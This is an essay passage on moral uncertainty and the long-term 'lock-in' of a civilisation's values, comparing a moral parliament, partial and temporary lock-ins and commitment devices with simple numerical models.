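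Moorhouse and MacAskill's two options show the same pattern. If all views are scaled to agree on the gap between extinction and the best feasible future, the safety-focused option wins even for someone with 99.9% credence in the linear view and 0.1% in the half-bounded one. On the pairwise scale, a credence of about 1 in 32,000 in the linear view is enough to make the upside-focused option win for someone otherwise sure of the fully bounded view. Arguments about expected value can therefore turn into arguments about which theory assigns the highest stakes.

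A defender can reply that small chances of great wrongs ought to matter. A person who thinks there is a 5% chance that her factory is poisoning a river shouldn't ignore that chance just because the factory probably isn't. But it is difficult to take stakes seriously without letting a theory determine the decision merely because it assigns larger ones.

Szabo and colleagues propose replacing the average with a median, so that an option's value is the median of the theories' evaluations, weighted by credence. They prove that this rule is never fanatical, but acknowledge that a theory with more than half the credence then determines every evaluation, however high the stakes are on the other theories. As a compromise, they suggest dropping the most extreme evaluations at each end and averaging the rest. The median still requires a common scale. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, it favours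 the safety-focused option on both the scales just described, but the upside-focused option if the gap in value between the worst and best feasible futures is the same on every view.

### A parliament of moral theories

Other methods avoid comparing stakes. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, discuss the rule of following whichever theory one finds most credible. Its results depend on how one counts theories. Someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism, split equally among ten versions, and 10% in egoism would have to act as an egoist. Choosing the option most likely to be permissible avoids this problem. If each view permits only its best option, this rule selects the safety-focused option, which is best on views with two thirds of the credence. In the simpler example, it selects a modest lock-in whenever b is above 50%. But it would do so even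 if a modest lock-in were catastrophic on the minority view and only slightly beneficial on the majority view.

Newberry and Ord prefer a proposal that Bostrom (2009) sketched as a metaphor. The person imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote, and she does what the parliament decides. In the version that Newberry and Ord tentatively favour, an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. This gives the delegates of a theory with a third of the seats something to bargain with, because the other delegates can't outvote them every time.

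If the three delegations voted on the two options without bargaining, the safety-focused option would have a two-thirds chance of winning. All of them might do better with a compromise. Suppose someone proposes a third option with a 25% chance of eutopia, a 60% chance of common-sense utopia, a 15% chance of extinction and no chance of dystopia:

| | Linear delegates | Fully bounded delegates | Half-bounded delegates |
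|---|---|---|---|
| Vote without a bargain | 0.23 | 0.71 | −333 |
| Compromise | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

All the delegates prefer the compromise. Each compares the two rows only by her own theory, so they need no common scale. The half-bounded delegates fear dystopia so much that they would prefer even certain extinction to a vote without bargaining, so the other delegates could demand large concessions from them. The parliament may therefore give too little protection to a theory on which the stakes are terrible, whereas an average gives such a theory too much power.

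Delegates in such a parliament can ordinarily trade their votes on issues they care little about for support on other issues. A lock-in that settles everything leaves no later issues to trade, so the losing delegates can only be compensated within the lock-in itself. The random element is also harder to accept when a choice is irreversible. A theory with a third of the seats would win about a third of many small decisions, but it would get everything or nothing from a single permanent one. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss dividing charitable donations among causes in proportion to one's credence in the theories that recommend them. That is an attractive way to treat theories fairly when there is money to divide, but it doesn't help with a yes-or-no question.

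The delegates might agree to postpone the vote. Suppose two theories have half the seats each, and a century of inquiry would point to the true one 80% of the time. Credence in the theory it pointed to, and that theory's share of the seats, would then rise to 80%. Delegates convinced of their own theory would expect an 80% chance of ending up with 80% of the seats and a 20% chance of ending up with 20%, an average of 68%. Both delegations would therefore expect to gain by waiting, although at most one of them could be right. If inquiry were no better than a coin toss, each would expect to keep its 50%, and any risk of losing control in the meantime would be a reason to vote now.

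Isaac Levi's rule for choosing between conflicting evaluations has a built-in preference for delay. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Levi first discards every option that no credible evaluation ranks highest. From the rest, he selects those that best preserve the others, because he thinks a rational person should keep her options open. He then chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If a linear view favours the open future and a bounded view favours a modest lock-in, both options pass the first step. The second step rules out the lock-in, provided that the civilisation could still choose it later. If waiting might destroy that chance, the open future no longer clearly preserves both options, and the decision may depend on the comparison of worst outcomes, which favours lock-in if it really does guarantee common-sense utopia.

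## Can a partial or temporary lock-in beat both options?

Most of the comparisons so far have been between fixing the content of a civilisation's values permanently and leaving them unprotected. A constitution falls between the two, making some changes hard and leaving others easy. In the model of drift and correction, it alters the two yearly rates, δ and c, without setting both to zero.

### Slowing drift more than correction

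Suppose that some form of protection multiplies drift by m and correction by n. The long-run share of time under near-optimal values becomes

nc / (nc + mδ).

If m and n are equal, they cancel, and the threshold for lock-in stays the same. A civilisation that makes its values harder to change keeps its present ones for longer, whether they are good or bad. Over a limited future, this moves the value of the open future only part of the way towards p, the value of locking in, so an even slowdown cannot beat both of the original options.

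A partial or temporary lock-in can beat both full lock-in and leaving the future open if it slows drift more than it slows correction. The table uses the drift-heavy case with p at 0.4, and in the last column, the yearly chance that the future ends is 0.01, as before.

| Arrangement | Drift rate | Correction rate | Long-run share | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
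| Both rates halved | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Drift halved, correction cut by a third | 0.01 | 0.0067 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Drift halved | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Drift halved, correction doubled | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Content locked in | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Halving drift alone is enough to beat both the unprotected future and the lock-in, and so is cutting it by slightly more than a quarter. But if halving drift also reduces the civilisation's capacity for correction by more than a third, it would do better to lock in the content of its values.

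The learning-heavy case leaves less room for improvement. If protection halves drift and slows correction by 30%, the long-run share rises from 0.80 to 0.85, but the value of the future falls slightly, from 0.686 to 0.679. The value falls because the civilisation probably starts with mistaken values and now takes longer to correct them.

### The lock-in paradox

Some proposals are meant to reduce drift without restricting debate. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests requiring AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and buying military AI from several providers so that no single company or leader controls all of it. These measures would make it harder for a small group to seize power and impose its values, without preventing people from changing their minds.

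Other proposals aim to speed up correction. A Happier World, a video channel that made a series about *What We Owe the Future*, favours "charter cities", autonomous communities that try out different laws. It cites the special economic zone that China created around Shenzhen in 1979. Average yearly income there grew 200-fold in forty years, and the zone's success inspired reforms elsewhere in the country. A failed experiment harms one city, and others can avoid repeating it. People could judge Shenzhen's policies by incomes, but there is no comparable measure of whether a city run by Marxists or environmentalists has found better values.

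MacAskill argues that a civilisation has to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He calls this the "lock-in paradox" in a passage that Hanson quotes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. MacAskill's candidates include certain forms of free speech, and international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops a company from dominating a market. He thinks that if everything were left to competition, whichever ideology built the strongest army and suppressed the rest would control the future.

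There is no contradiction here, because one lock-in fixes content and the other fixes a procedure. The practical difficulty is that somebody has to enforce the rules. Hanson guesses that values would converge much faster if central organisations regulated competition between cultures. The institution that halves drift in the drift-heavy case might also abandon its purpose and impose worthless values for ever. A yearly chance of about 0.16% that this happens would cancel its advantage over locking in present values, and about 0.3% would cancel its advantage over no protection. These limits are very low, although an institution that enforced fixed values might betray them too.

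The philosopher Eric Schliesser thinks MacAskill pays too little attention to institutions. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, he argues that anyone who fears rigid values should study the practices that prevent empires and keep cultures diverse without permanent war. In the drift-heavy figures, a small difference in how reliable an institution is can matter more than a large difference in how well it protects debate, which partly supports his view.

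### A procedure has its own chance of being right

Owen Cotton-Barratt makes a more ambitious case for procedures in *Beyond Maxipok* (maxipok is the principle of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe). He argues that a great future requires many correct decisions, which a civilisation is very unlikely to make by luck, so most great futures must be ones in which some process makes good decisions systematically. He calls this "good reflective governance" and thinks it may be a basin of attraction, a state that a system tends to stay in once it gets there. A civilisation that reasons well would want its successors to reason at least as well, so it would protect and improve its methods.

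Badly aimed processes can be just as stable. Cotton-Barratt mentions a thoughtful AI system that wants only to make paperclips, and a dictatorship that reflects at length but misses what is valuable. A civilisation that locks in a procedure is therefore taking a gamble of its own. Let s be the chance that the procedure is sound. Suppose that a sound one leads to good values 90% of the time in the long run and an unsound one 10% of the time. Over a very long future, locking in the procedure is worth

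0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.1 + 0.8s.

This exceeds 0.4, the value of locking in present values, when s is above 0.375. It exceeds the value of an unprotected future when s is above 0.29 in the drift-heavy case and 0.875 in the learning-heavy case.

There is some reason to think s is higher than p. Forethought argues that the range of good enough methods of reflection is much broader than the range of good enough values. People may discover and fix a flaw in their method, but they will probably try to preserve values that are slightly wrong. But *Convergence and Compromise*, also from Forethought, raises doubts about moral convergence, so even a sound method may lead to good values less than 90% of the time.

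Having one process settle everything could also raise the average value of the future, even if no individual score improves on average. In the toy model that multiplies five independent scores, the average future is worth about 0.03. If a single decision-maker gets all five equally right or equally wrong, the average rises to about 0.17. Forethought calls this argument for centralised decisions intriguing but, given the terrible record of centralised power, wants people to examine it much more closely before acting on it.

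No procedure is neutral among values. Free speech favours ideas that persuade people, and free migration favours societies that people want to live in. Someone who believes that God has already revealed the whole of morality may see open debate mainly as a source of drift away from it. Cotton-Barratt accepts that a good process must include some foundational moral values as well as principles of good thinking. *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, a review in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, connects MacAskill's hope for a morally exploratory world with free speech, free markets, secure property rights, toleration and the rule of law. A socialist might agree that a civilisation should keep exploring but reject free markets and secure property rights.

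People who disagree about nearly everything else can nevertheless accept the same procedure. Each of the five factions discussed earlier might agree to a fair debate because it expects to win. At most one of them can be right, so the agreement may weaken once the others see that they are losing. The factions are more likely to accept a procedure, and perhaps to bind themselves to it, before anyone can tell whom it will favour.

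That is an argument for choosing a procedure early, but Cotton-Barratt thinks it is too soon to commit to one. Nobody yet knows which ingredients a good process needs. He worries more about leaving one out than about including too many, because a good process can discard what it doesn't need, though some ingredients might distort the process from within. He recommends promoting truth-seeking, cooperation and sincerity, so that later people are more likely to choose well. Yet *Owen Cotton-Barratt's Quick takes* also describes a sort of race to have a good process steering the future before a bad one does.

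Procedures can also become permanent without anyone intending it, so a civilisation that puts off choosing one may be stuck with the one it already has. For example, researchers have proposed voting methods that are far better than plurality voting, such as letting people approve of as many candidates as they like. According to Forethought, hardly any major institution has adopted them, because a new voting method shifts power, and those who would lose it can usually block the change.

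### A lock-in that is meant to end

A group that isn't ready to fix values or procedures for good could secure its control for a limited period and use the time for inquiry. In the waiting model, the risk of losing control limits how long inquiry is worth continuing. A temporary lock-in removes that risk for T years, while the group's chance of being right rises along the same curve as before, to A_T. The new danger is that the lock-in never ends. If this happens with probability e, and the civilisation is then stuck with its original guess, the plan is worth

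e·p + (1 − e)·A_T.

In the learning-heavy case, 80 years of secure inquiry raise the chance of being right from 0.4 to about 0.80. Ordinary waiting was worth 0.56 at best, so the temporary lock-in is better as long as e is below about 0.6. It is also better than locking in permanently today, whatever e is, because its worst outcome is that same permanent lock-in.

This assumes that people who refuse to give up temporary power would preserve the original guess, but they may not. If they impose worthless values instead, the first term disappears, and temporary lock-in beats ordinary waiting only if e is below about 0.30. In the drift-heavy case, where the group would otherwise lock in at once, 80 secure years raise its chance of being right to 0.68, so temporary lock-in is better if e is below about 0.41. Temporary protection can therefore make inquiry worthwhile for a group that would otherwise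 have too little time for it.

Secure control might also slow inquiry, for instance if officials discouraged criticism. In the learning-heavy case, the largest acceptable values of e are then:

| Speed of inquiry under the lock-in | Chance of being right after 80 years | If failure preserves the original guess | If failure imposes worthless values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
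| Half | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| A quarter | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| A fifth | 0.54 | None | None |

If inquiry runs at less than about 24% of its normal speed, an 80-year lock-in is worse than ordinary waiting even if it is certain to end on time. A longer lock-in could make up for slow inquiry, but it would also give the people in charge longer to make their power permanent.

### Why temporary power may last

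The main reason to expect a high e is lock-in escape velocity, in which each secure period helps rulers obtain a longer one. In the Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill adds that the scope of a lock-in can grow with its length. A group might at first secure only its hold on power, then later lock in particular laws. Or the world might agree on a few minimal moral norms that gradually lead to much more extensive ones.

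Advanced AI would strengthen both the motives and the means for this. Rulers who could live indefinitely would have selfish reasons to keep power forever, even without an ideology to protect, and their AI advisers could tell them how. Fast technological change would also give them good reasons to take emergency measures, and cameras installed to stop terrorists would help the government stop its opponents.

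*How to Make the Future Better* proposes that major new laws and institutions expire unless people reauthorise them. The limit could be a number of years or an amount of computation. A computation limit matters if AI systems do much of a civilisation's thinking, because twenty years might then contain far more debate, and far more opportunities for scheming, than they do now. Forethought particularly recommends temporary rules for questions people aren't yet wise enough to decide well, such as the rights of AI systems and the use of resources in space.

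Temporary lock-in is an old idea. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living generation. An 80-year lock-in on Jefferson's schedule would come up for renewal four times. If the people in charge are equally likely each time to ignore the deadline and stay for good, that chance must be below about 21% for e to stay under 0.60. If they would impose worthless values, it must be below about 9%. Jefferson's reasoning would also need revising if the living generation never died. Forethought suggests that we should then perhaps treat people's distant future selves as if they were different people.

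Intelsat, an international project that built the first global satellite communications network, shows that a temporary agreement can work. Its members began under interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped to persuade countries other than the United States to join. But controlling a satellite network for nine years did not give anyone the means to control it permanently, so Intelsat is weak evidence that a temporary agreement would work for a government with AI police.

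Renewal dates have a drawback too, because rival groups may put enormous resources into gaining influence just before each one. Frequent renewals give them more occasions for this, while rare ones give the people in power more time to prepare. It also matters what happens when nobody can agree, because a law's supporters have to win a vote if it lapses by default but only have to prevent one if it continues by default.

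The technology that makes permanent lock-in possible might also help enforce an end date. MacAskill imagines an AGI enforcing a constitution. If that constitution included an expiry date, the AGI could enforce the date against the people who wrote it. If an AGI could reliably preserve values for millions of years, it should also be able to reliably give up power after 80 years, unless those writers could alter its goals. But then they could also alter the values it was supposed to preserve.

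### Limits with freedom inside them

Economists have studied a smaller version of this problem, in which a person wants to keep her future self from giving in to temptation but still be able to respond to news. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) ask which options she should remove in advance.

For example, suppose she has $100 to spend over two years, with no interest, and the value of spending grows with its logarithm. Let θ be how much she needs money in the first year compared with the second. She will learn θ only when the first year begins, and nobody else can check it. For now, any value from 0.5 to 1.5 is equally likely. She also knows that she will then give the second year only a fraction β of the weight she now thinks it deserves.

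If β is 0.8 and θ turns out to be above 1.2, she will want to spend more than $60 in the first year. Her present self wouldn't approve of that under any circumstances, because even the greatest possible need justifies only $60. She therefore loses nothing by ruling out such choices. The best limit is stricter still, and applies whenever θ is above a level θ_p that satisfies

θ_p / β = the average of θ over all values above θ_p.

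Here θ_p is 1, and she should require herself to save at least $44.44, but can choose freely above that. With a stronger temptation, at β = 0.6, the minimum rises to $48.28. If β is 0.5 or less, she should commit to saving exactly $50.

Amador and his co-authors prove that such a minimum is the best policy on its own if high levels of need don't become unlikely too quickly. Otherwise she may do better to also remove some options in the middle of the range. *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2013) corrects two of their results and shows that the best arrangement sometimes includes "money burning", in which a person must waste resources to get certain options.

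Athey, Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe found a similar pattern in monetary policy. A central bank knows things about the economy that the public does not, but it is tempted to stimulate growth with surprise inflation. The stronger this temptation, the less discretion the bank should have, and if the temptation is strong enough, the bank should have none. A legal cap on inflation can achieve the best result for society.

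The equivalent for values would be to forbid only what present people would reject no matter what their successors learned, such as creating vast numbers of minds to torture them, and leave everything else open. But in the savings problem, the later self differs from the earlier one only by a known bias, and the earlier self's preferences are treated as correct. Present people do not know which way values will drift, and their own values may need correcting. Many slave owners would have put abolition on the list of things that no evidence could justify. A short list of prohibitions is therefore safer than a long one, though even a single item could be a mistake.

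### Rules that people can override at a cost

Instead of an absolute limit, people can set one that they can break if they accept a penalty. Susanne Lohmann analysed this in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992). A government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. This keeps average inflation low, but the banker then does too little to help when output falls. The government therefore keeps the power to dismiss the banker, although using it would do the government some harm. In ordinary times, that harm outweighs the benefit of dismissal, so the banker can ignore the government's wishes. In an extreme shock, the banker knows that the benefit has become larger than the harm, and gives way.

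Applied to values, this would mean a constitution that later generations could amend only with considerable effort, for example by winning several votes over many years. Small changes in fashion wouldn't justify that effort, but the discovery of a serious moral error would. The guardians of the constitution might give way before anyone had to override them, as Lohmann's banker does.

But while both the government and the banker can see a recession, people who have lost good values may be just as convinced that they have found a serious error as people who have corrected bad ones. A cost of this kind filters changes by how strongly people want them. If strength of conviction has nothing to do with being right, the cost blocks the same proportion of good and bad changes, which again slows drift and correction equally.

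Such a rule must be selective to beat both original options in the drift-heavy case. If it blocks half of the changes for the worse, it must let through more than two thirds of the changes for the better. Requiring two successive generations to approve an amendment might achieve this if bad ideas lose support faster than good ones. The Cathars' fate shows that good ideas can also disappear if their opponents are ruthless enough, so the rule would also have to protect the losing side between the two votes.
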